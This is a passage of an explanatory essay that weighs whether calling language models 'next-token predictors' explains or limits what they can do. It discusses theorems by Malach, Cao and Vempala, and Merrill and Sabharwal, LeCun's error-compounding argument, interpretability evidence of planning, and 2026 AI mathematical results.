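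People can also predict something without knowing its cause. Someone with many years of tide tables for one harbour could extend them by fitting repeating cycles, without knowing that the Moon affects tides. Their ignorance would show when they had to predict the tides in another harbour.

Conversely, understanding what produced a text isn't always enough to predict it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* gives an example in which a writer chooses the primes 89 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "The prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97." The process is easy to understand, but anyone who has to complete the sentence after "are" must factor the number, which computer scientists believe is intractable when the primes are large enough. The example also supports Sutskever's argument, because predicting a text can take more skill than writing it did. This is one way that training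 on human writing could make a model more skilled than the writers.

Sutskever's argument is about what sufficiently good prediction would require, but in a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, he said that existing models generalise dramatically worse than people.

Explaining a model's abilities by its skill at prediction risks being a tautology. A model answers "17+25=" correctly by giving a high probability to "4" and then to "2", which is also what it means to predict the correct text well. Saying that it is good at sums because it is good at predicting correct sums therefore explains almost nothing. An informative explanation has to include what the network learned that lets it predict so well.

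Shanahan makes the more modest claim that next-token prediction is enough to solve unseen reasoning problems, though unreliably. His idea is that a suitable prompt makes the solution a likely continuation of the text. After "sing, sang; ring, rang; drink", for example, the most likely next word is "drank", and a few worked problems can set up a more complicated pattern. Shanahan originally wrote that many tasks "can be reduced to next-token prediction". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he said that "cast as" would have been better and that he did not endorse a reductionist view. The change matters because anyone can cast a logic problem as a sentence to complete, and doing so leaves open how the solver completes it.

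If the claim that prediction is enough means that every next-token predictor can solve such problems, it is false, since Goldberg's model can't. If it means only that some next-token predictor could, then in the output sense it is true of every ability, because the chain rule allows a device to write any answer one token at a time. The more interesting claim is that training on next-token prediction produces the ability, given a suitable network and enough text. That is sometimes true, but Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed to learn to plan routes even when trained on that exact task. The achievements of today's chatbots can't settle the matter, because post-training also contributed to them.

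### What the theorems add

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that even a very simple next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, provided that the training text shows the steps of the calculation. The predictor in the theorem is linear, meaning that it chooses the next token by comparing weighted sums of its inputs.

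A linear predictor that has to answer immediately can't even compute whether two binary digits, x and y, are different. Suppose it writes 1 when w₁x + w₂y is at least a threshold t and 0 otherwise. It must write 0 when both digits are 0, so t must be positive. It must write 1 when only one digit is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least t. But then two 1s give a sum of at least 2t, which is more than t, so the predictor writes 1 when it should write 0.

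The predictor can solve the problem with one intermediate token. It first writes a token z, which is 1 if x + y is at least 2. It then writes 1 as its answer if x + y − 2z is at least 1.

| x | y | z | x + y − 2z | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any efficient computer program can be broken down into steps like these. If the training text shows the result of every step, the predictor only has to learn one easy rule at a time.

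Intermediate tokens make the text longer, and Malach calls the number that a task requires its length complexity. One of his examples is working out whether an unknown selection from n binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. A linear predictor can learn this efficiently with a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the logarithm of n. Without them, methods such as gradient descent need on the order of 2ⁿ steps, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 digits.

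The theorem guarantees that a suitable training text exists for each function, but not that anyone has written it, and people usually leave out most of their working. The theorem also applies to multiplying two numbers and then adding 1, which is about as easy to compute as the correct product, so there is a text from which the same predictor would learn to get every product wrong. To explain why a particular model multiplies correctly, we would have to know what its training text contained and what the model learned from it.

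*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, published in December 2025 by Xinyuan Cao and Santosh Vempala, doesn't require the text to show any working. Cao and Vempala consider a checker, which is a program that reads the beginning of a text and the next k tokens, then either flags them or does not. It might flag unmatched brackets, for instance. Roughly, the checker's advantage is

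a = share of the model's passages flagged − share of real passages flagged

If it flags 30% of the model's passages and 2% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.28.

Cao and Vempala prove that minimising the next-token penalty, with a suitable choice of network size, produces a model against which no checker up to a given size has more than a small advantage. The network doesn't have to be larger for longer documents. The proof works by using a successful checker to improve the model:

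1. Suppose some checker has advantage a.
2. Multiply the probability of each continuation it flags by e⁻ᵃ, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Doing this to one block of k tokens after another lowers the average penalty per token by at least a²/4k.
3. A somewhat larger network can carry out this correction itself.
4. So if the best network of that larger size doesn't lower the penalty by that much, no such checker exists.

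Nobody has to find the checker or know what it would look for. But the guaranteed improvement is small, and for the bracket checker, with k = 20, it is 0.28² ÷ 80, or about 0.001. A model could therefore be very close to the lowest possible penalty and still get its brackets wrong in more than a quarter of passages, so "well enough" in Sutskever's argument may have to mean extremely well.

The result depends on several assumptions:

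- The networks are recurrent, which means that they read one token at a time and carry a memory forward, as Karpathy's did. Most current language models are transformers.
- Training finds the best network of a given size, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.
- The checkers have limited size and running time, and each judges only k new tokens at once.
- The network may need a running time that grows exponentially with k. This seems unavoidable for some texts, because a small checker can multiply prime factors to see whether they are right, so a model that satisfies it must be able to find them.
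- Training minimises the penalty over the whole distribution of possible texts. Cao and Vempala leave open how large a sample would be enough.

Under these conditions, the theorem explains why a model's text stays coherent well beyond the next token. It doesn't imply that the text is true, because the standard of comparison is the training text, including its mistakes. It also doesn't show how close a particular model such as Fable comes to meeting the conditions. If two models met them and had learned from the same distribution of text, no checker of this type could find much difference between them. When two models do differ, we have to look for the cause in their training text, their later training or how far each fell short of the conditions.

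### What explains the differences

The size of the network and the amount of training explain a good deal. Pietsch describes measurements in which the penalty on new text falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of computing. For parameters the relation is

penalty ∝ N⁻ʸ

where N is the number of parameters. If y were 0.08, a network ten times as large would have a penalty about 17% lower. The pattern held over six orders of magnitude for parameters and eight for computing. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which is 17,500 times as many as Karpathy's Linux networks. But these laws describe the average penalty, and a small change in the penalty can hide a large change in what a model can do.

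Architecture also matters. Malach trained a linear network on very simple children's stories and compared it with two transformers that write the same kind of story. GPT-4 graded the output of all three.

| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Plot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger transformer | 33 million | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| Smaller transformer | 1 million | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| Linear network | 162 million | 6.3 | 5.2 |

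One of the linear network's stories began, "Alice was tired, so she decided to go on an adventure." The network scored lower than the smaller transformer, but its grades varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Still, it had about 160 times as many parameters as the transformer and did no better, so size alone is not enough.

Malach's other experiment shows how much the training data can matter. He trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using text that spelled out each step of long multiplication. Training covered three quarters of all possible pairs. On 1,000 of the remaining pairs, the network got 96.9% of the products exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4 and 1.2% for GPT-3.5 in tests from the same period. Goat, a transformer also trained on intermediate steps, scored 96.9%.

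Malach concludes that much of the power of language models comes from next-token training on good data, and not necessarily from a particular architecture. Next-token training does contribute here, because it makes every line of the working something to predict. But GPT-3.5 was also trained on next-token prediction, so this can't explain why it scored so much lower. The worked steps are a more likely reason, though the models also differed in how they split numbers into tokens and in how specialised they were. The steps weren't enough by themselves, since a transformer with 70 million parameters trained on the same steps got only 72% of individual digits right, compared with 99.5% for the larger network.

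More recently, Wen and colleagues (2026) made a next-token predictor much better at copying by changing its architecture to use a new positional encoding.

Systems can differ even when they use the same network. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so someone who asks both to break into a computer system may get different results. It is harder to say why Fable 5.2 scored 16.7 points higher than Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 2.0, because a benchmark score doesn't separate the effects of data, size and post-training.

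*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* argues that architecture, training objective, size and data are often not enough to establish what a model can do, and that researchers also have to study the behaviour and inner workings of trained models. In one of Karpathy's networks, for example, a unit became active inside quotation marks and inactive outside them, although nobody had designed it to do this. In a network trained on Wikipedia, another unit was active between the double square brackets that mark a link.

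Units like these could explain why Karpathy's networks closed their brackets more reliably than Goldberg's model. A model whose input is only the last 20 letters cannot detect a bracket that opened 50 letters ago, whereas a network with such a unit can keep track of it. But Karpathy only observed the units, and could clearly interpret about 5% of them. To confirm that a network closes its quotations because of one particular unit, a researcher would have to switch that unit off and check whether the network leaves more quotations unclosed.

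## Whether the category shows what models cannot do

To find out whether a network plans, researchers normally have to test it or look inside. They could skip this if the category "next-token predictor" already ruled planning out, which is what people suggest when they say that a chatbot cannot plan or reason because it only predicts tokens. Written out, the argument is:

1. This model is a next-token predictor.
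2. Next-token predictors do not plan or reason.
3. So this model does not plan or reason.

Line 1 is plainly true of a chatbot only in the output sense, and in that sense nothing supports line 2. If a mathematician works out a proof and then sends it by telegraph, the proof arrives one symbol at a time, but the mathematician still planned it. The output sense covers any device that would send the same symbols, whether or not it plans.

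Line 2 is more plausible in the training sense. Pretraining rewards matching existing text and never directly rewards planning, and Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed to learn route planning when trained this way. But a post-trained chatbot only partly fits the label in this sense, so line 1 is doubtful. The argument sounds convincing largely because "next-token predictor" can change meaning between the two lines.

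Line 2 is also a generic claim, and generic claims allow exceptions. Birds fly and a penguin is a bird, but it doesn't follow that penguins fly. To rule out planning in a particular model, line 2 would have to mean that no next-token predictor plans, and a single one that planned would refute that claim.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call a closely related argument the redescription fallacy. It holds that because pretraining reduces errors in next-token prediction, a model only predicts tokens and so can't have abilities such as reasoning. Much like Piper and Alexander, they object that this ignores post-training and confuses a system's training objective with what the system does. They don't reject every argument based on how a system is built, though, since mathematicians can prove that some architectures can't compute certain things.

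### What the word "just" adds

People who make this argument usually say that the model is *just* a next-token predictor. That could mean that the model does whatever it does by predicting tokens, which would not rule out reasoning. A calculator adds just by switching transistors on and off.

"Just" could also mean that the network contains only statistics about which tokens tend to follow which, as Goldberg's letter-counting model does. That would leave little room for planning. But this is a claim about the inside of the network, and we can't establish it from the form of the output. A speaker who switches between the two meanings can defend the harmless one and then draw a conclusion that only the stronger one supports.

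The strong meaning is false of at least one small next-token predictor. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Researchers trained this network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained simple detectors on the network's internal activity, and these identified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a version of the network trained without any games that began with one of the four played just as well in those games.

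The network also uses this record of the board. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers altered the activity that represented one square, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

Othello-GPT fits the label "next-token predictor" in both the output and the training sense, yet it contains much more than counts of which move follows which. It is not good evidence of planning, because later work suggests that it works out the board position with many separate and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb, and there is no evidence that it plays out future moves before choosing one.

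### The argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has given an argument that does include a route from the category to a failure. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes his slides. Let e be the probability that any token the model writes takes it outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

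P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and an answer of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the chance of success halves roughly every 70 tokens at this error rate, and every 700 tokens at 0.1%.

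A Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces a post in which LeCun concluded that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem, so a solution would require models that are fluent without being autoregressive.

The algebra is correct, but Miranda points out that it assumes that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error.

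The first assumption matters because many tokens carry almost no risk of error. After "the United States of", a model is very unlikely to choose the wrong word. If only 10 tokens in a 1,000-token answer involve a real decision, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest are certain to be right, the answer is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

Whether errors are independent matters even more. A model might misinterpret one question in a hundred and get every token of that answer wrong, but answer all the others perfectly. Each token would still have a 1% chance of being wrong, but 99% of the answers would be entirely correct, however long they were. Real errors probably fall somewhere between this extreme and complete independence.

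Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether the process might correct itself. To see what difference this would make, suppose that a model is either on track or in error. At each step it goes from on track to in error with probability e, and from in error back to on track with probability r. Let s be the long-run share of steps in error. In the long run the model must enter the error state as often as it leaves it:

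(1 − s) × e = s × r, so s = e / (e + r)

If e is 0.01 and r is 0.5, then s is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%. With e at 1%, the table shows the chance that a model which starts on track is in error after a given number of tokens.

| Chance of recovery at each step | In error after 100 tokens | In error after 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 43.4% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
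| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

LeCun's formula gives the top row. In the other rows, the risk levels off instead of climbing towards certainty.

A model that recovers from mistakes still makes them, and its chance of writing 1,000 tokens without one remains 0.00004. Recovery therefore helps only when a corrected answer counts as a success. It usually does in a sum or an essay, but it may not when an AI agent has already deleted the wrong files.

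LeCun could reply that a token leaves the set of correct answers only if no later text can correct it, so e counts only fatal errors. Under this definition recovery is impossible, but e is also much lower, because "43, no, 42" counts as a correct answer to 17+25. The rate at which models write something false therefore can't be used as the value of e.

How often deployed models recover is an empirical question. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to the success rates of real systems at different lengths, but reports no data. The post also suggests that the important comparison may be between models with and without a checker, because a checker lets a system discard a bad step and try again.

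Even if all three assumptions held, the formula would apply to anything that takes n steps with an independent chance of a fatal error at each, not just to next-token predictors. Examples include a diffusion model filling in 1,000 blanks and a person doing a long calculation without correcting mistakes. People manage long calculations because they check their work and fix their errors.

### LeCun's position in 2026

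LeCun still thinks that large language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. The reasons he gives now have less to do with the length of an answer. In an interview with James Manyika of Google, which appeared as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he names three limits:

- Language models learn to predict every detail of their input. This works for text, because there is a finite number of possible words and a model can give each one a probability. It fails for video, where nobody knows how to produce a useful distribution over all possible next frames.
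- They lack what he calls a world model, which predicts the state of the world after an imagined action. A system with a world model could plan by searching for the actions that lead to a desired state.
- Experts can train them on common questions but never on all the unusual ones, so a system that seemed very clever can suddenly look stupid.

LeCun adds that "there's no search in a pure LLM". Some systems do search, by generating many candidate answers and using a second network to choose among them, but he says these are no longer pure LLMs. It is reasonable to distinguish a predictor from a larger system that contains one, but if a pure LLM is by definition one that doesn't search, then "it can't search because it is a pure LLM" only restates the definition. That explanation also doesn't apply to products that add search.

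The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that LeCun said in October 2026 that next-word prediction excels at tasks with predictable sequences, such as coding and mathematics, and that most information in the real world is far less predictable. When Elon Musk said in November that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis marked the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun replied that there were still no level-5 self-driving cars (which can drive anywhere without a human) and no robots that could match an eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes users who answered that driverless cars already carry passengers, and that a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours has had 17 years of training.

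This position is narrower than the claim that autoregressive models are doomed, and easier to defend. It makes an exception for mathematics and code, where answers can be very long, and gives a reason to expect trouble with video and robots. But the missing cars and robots are evidence about what engineers have built so far. They don't show that a language model can't plan, and a household robot would also need good hands and sensors.

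### A model that plans a rhyme

Rhyming verse is a good test of whether a model plans, because a poet who doesn't think ahead may reach the end of a line with no suitable word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chatbot model of the time, completes a couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

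The researchers had expected the model to choose words one by one and look for a rhyme only at the end. They broke the network's internal activity into features, patterns that tend to appear with a particular word or idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" feature also raised the probability of some words before the rhyme, such as "like".

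An active feature might be a by-product that has no effect on the line, so the researchers intervened. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed it and added a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. They repeated the procedure on other poems, and about 70% of the time the line ended with the inserted word.

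This is planning, though of a modest kind. The network represents a word before writing it, and that representation changes both the end of the line and the words leading up to it. The network does this while producing one token at a time, so generating text that way doesn't prevent planning.

The experiment covered only one model and plans that reached only to the end of a line, and the intervention failed in about 30% of cases. The researchers traced the influences through a simplified substitute for the network, and they say their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Artificially inserting a feature may also push the network into states it would not reach by itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so the result doesn't show that pretraining alone would have produced this planning.

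Millière and Buckner mention a transformer trained on chess that learned a mechanism for looking several moves ahead, and similar mechanisms that researchers have found in language models that play text-based games. Goldstein and Levinstein describe more visible planning in coding agents, which often write out a plan as a list and then follow it, testing the code and trying again when something fails. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models, by contrast, could not plan a simple route. All of these are next-token predictors in the output sense, so we can't tell from the category which of them plan.

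### "Cannot" and the results of 2026

On 12 August 2026, *Scientific American* published Joseph Howlett's article *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, about Claude and the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude had made progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it.

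The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and expressed "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several different checkers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs.

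Other results support the same conclusion. OpenAI's models settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May and the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. Understanding AI reports that a month later OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, an event mathematicians call "The Drop".

If "next-token predictors cannot reason" means that they cannot produce long, original and correct mathematical arguments, these results refute it for the output sense. The length of the Riemann proof also shows that the compounding formula barely applies to systems that check their work. Even if each line were a single token, a model that wrote all 17 million lines in one attempt would need an error rate below about one in 25 million to have an even chance of making no mistake. A system with a checker can tolerate a much higher error rate because it can discard the lines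 that fail.

A defender of the "cannot" claim has a good reply in that the proof was not Claude's alone. Alpöge, an accomplished mathematician, worked with Claude for months, although the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Another good reply is that Claude is only partly a next-token predictor in the training sense, so its success does not show what a model with only pretraining could do. In a debate with LeCun, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind compared next-token prediction to evolution, since both can produce complex abilities from a simple rule at a huge scale. The Decoder reports that he cited models' success on Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. This success is good evidence against mere copying, but post-training may have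 contributed to it.

It is also uncertain how far the ability extends. Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the category will not explain the difference, because the model predicts tokens in both cases. A more likely explanation is that software can check a proof but nothing comparable can check a wedding plan, so good plans are much harder to reward during training.

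### Performance and understanding

A sceptic can accept all these results and reply that performance is not understanding. People sometimes rely on results they don't understand, as with the Riemann proof. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that the computer had accepted the proof but that he did not yet understand it.

The distinction is legitimate, but it changes what the category has to explain. The original claim was that a next-token predictor will fail at tasks that require reasoning, which anyone can check. The new claim is that it lacks understanding even when it succeeds. No proof, program or plan that a model produces could count against the new claim, and the claim can't be used to predict which tasks a model will get wrong. Someone who moves to it has dropped the original prediction but still uses the category to dismiss the model.

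One version of the reply remains testable. Millière and Buckner use cognitive scientists' distinction between performance, how well a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying ability the task is supposed to measure. A model can do well without competence if the answers were in its training data or if it relies on a superficial clue. It should then fail when someone changes the problem slightly. Models that solved advanced mathematics problems have failed on versions of the question "Is a kilogram of metal heavier than a kilogram of feathers?"

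Such failures are evidence, but they don't by themselves show that a system can't reason. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, and a study that Millière and Buckner describe found the same tendency in language models. We don't conclude from this tendency that people can't reason. To find out whether a model also has a general method, researchers have to look inside it. One group trained a transformer to follow chains of assignments in short computer programs, such as a = 7, b = a, c = b. The transformer used shallow shortcuts at first, but it ended up with a mechanism that traced the chain whatever the names and values were. Researchers have also found a general circuit for syllogisms in language models, but a model's knowledge of the world can override it when a conclusion follows logically but is false.

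Convincing written reasoning steps are not enough to show that a model reached its answer by following them. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which the validity of a model's written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer was correct. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps.

Philosophers also disagree about what reasoning is. On a demanding account by Paul Boghossian, a thinker makes an inference only if they take the premises to support the conclusion. If language models have no beliefs, they can't reason in this sense, even if they can prove theorems. But a critic would have to show separately that they have no beliefs, since the fact that a system outputs token probabilities doesn't settle the question. On less demanding accounts, reasoning only requires general procedures that respond to the structure of a problem, and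 the transformer that traces assignments comes close to meeting that standard.

### A limit that does follow from the kind

Some arguments that infer a model's limits from its category are sound. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, for example, have proved limits on fixed-depth transformers, a different category from next-token predictors. In these networks, each token passes through the same number of layers, perhaps 80, regardless of the prompt's length.

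Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and a prompt lists swaps such as "exchange the cups in positions 2 and 5". The model has to give the final order immediately. Updating the order after each swap would take 1,000 consecutive updates for 1,000 swaps, but the network has only 80 layers. It could instead work in parallel, combining the first swap with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, and then combining the results. This takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, so the number of rounds still grows slowly with the number of swaps, while the number of layers is fixed.

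This doesn't prove that the task is impossible, because there might be a cleverer method. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that if a transformer stores its numbers with limited precision, circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute anything it computes in one run. These circuits are built from simple gates that take a majority vote of their inputs, and their size grows only moderately with the length of the input. Complexity theorists generally believe that the cup problem lies outside TC⁰, the class of problems such circuits can solve. If so, no such transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer immediately and correctly for lists of every length.

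The argument from fixed depth succeeds where the argument from next-token prediction fails because "fixed depth" describes how the system computes. It limits how many operations the system can perform in sequence, whereas "next-token predictor" specifies only the form of the output or the training objective. The conclusion also holds for every fixed-depth system because it follows from a proof rather than a generic generalization.

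"Next-token predictor" would be the wrong category for explaining this limit. BERT has the same limit because it is also a fixed-depth transformer, although it was trained to fill in blanks. Recurrent networks like Karpathy's predict the next token but can avoid the limit, because they update a memory with each token. To track the cups, such a network needs to store only which of the 120 possible orders they are in.

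Even a sound argument of this kind doesn't establish how many swaps a particular model can handle, and a large model may handle any list that people are likely to give it. The argument also depends on an unproven belief about TC⁰, and complexity theorists can be wrong about such beliefs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. That disproof doesn't affect the result about transformers, but it is a reason to remember that the result depends on an unproven assumption.

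The limit changes if the model can write out its steps:

| Swap | Order the model writes |
| --- | --- |
| Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Positions 1 and 3 | C E B D A |

Each line depends only on the line before it and the next swap, so it takes the same amount of work however long the list is. The text serves as memory, and the model runs through all its layers again for each new token. Malach's linear predictor benefited from intermediate tokens in a similar way.

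How much this helps depends on the number of steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that intermediate tokens add only a little to what transformers can solve if their number grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If it grows in proportion to the length, transformers can solve problems like the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that also grows as a fixed power of the length. These theorems show that suitable networks exist, but not that training will produce them.

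So a transformer can get past the limit on its depth by writing one token at a time, which LeCun's argument treats as the source of the trouble. Both arguments apply to the table of cups. A wrong order on one line makes every later line wrong too, unless the model goes back and checks. With a 1% chance of error per line and no checking, it would almost never have the right answer after 1,000 swaps.
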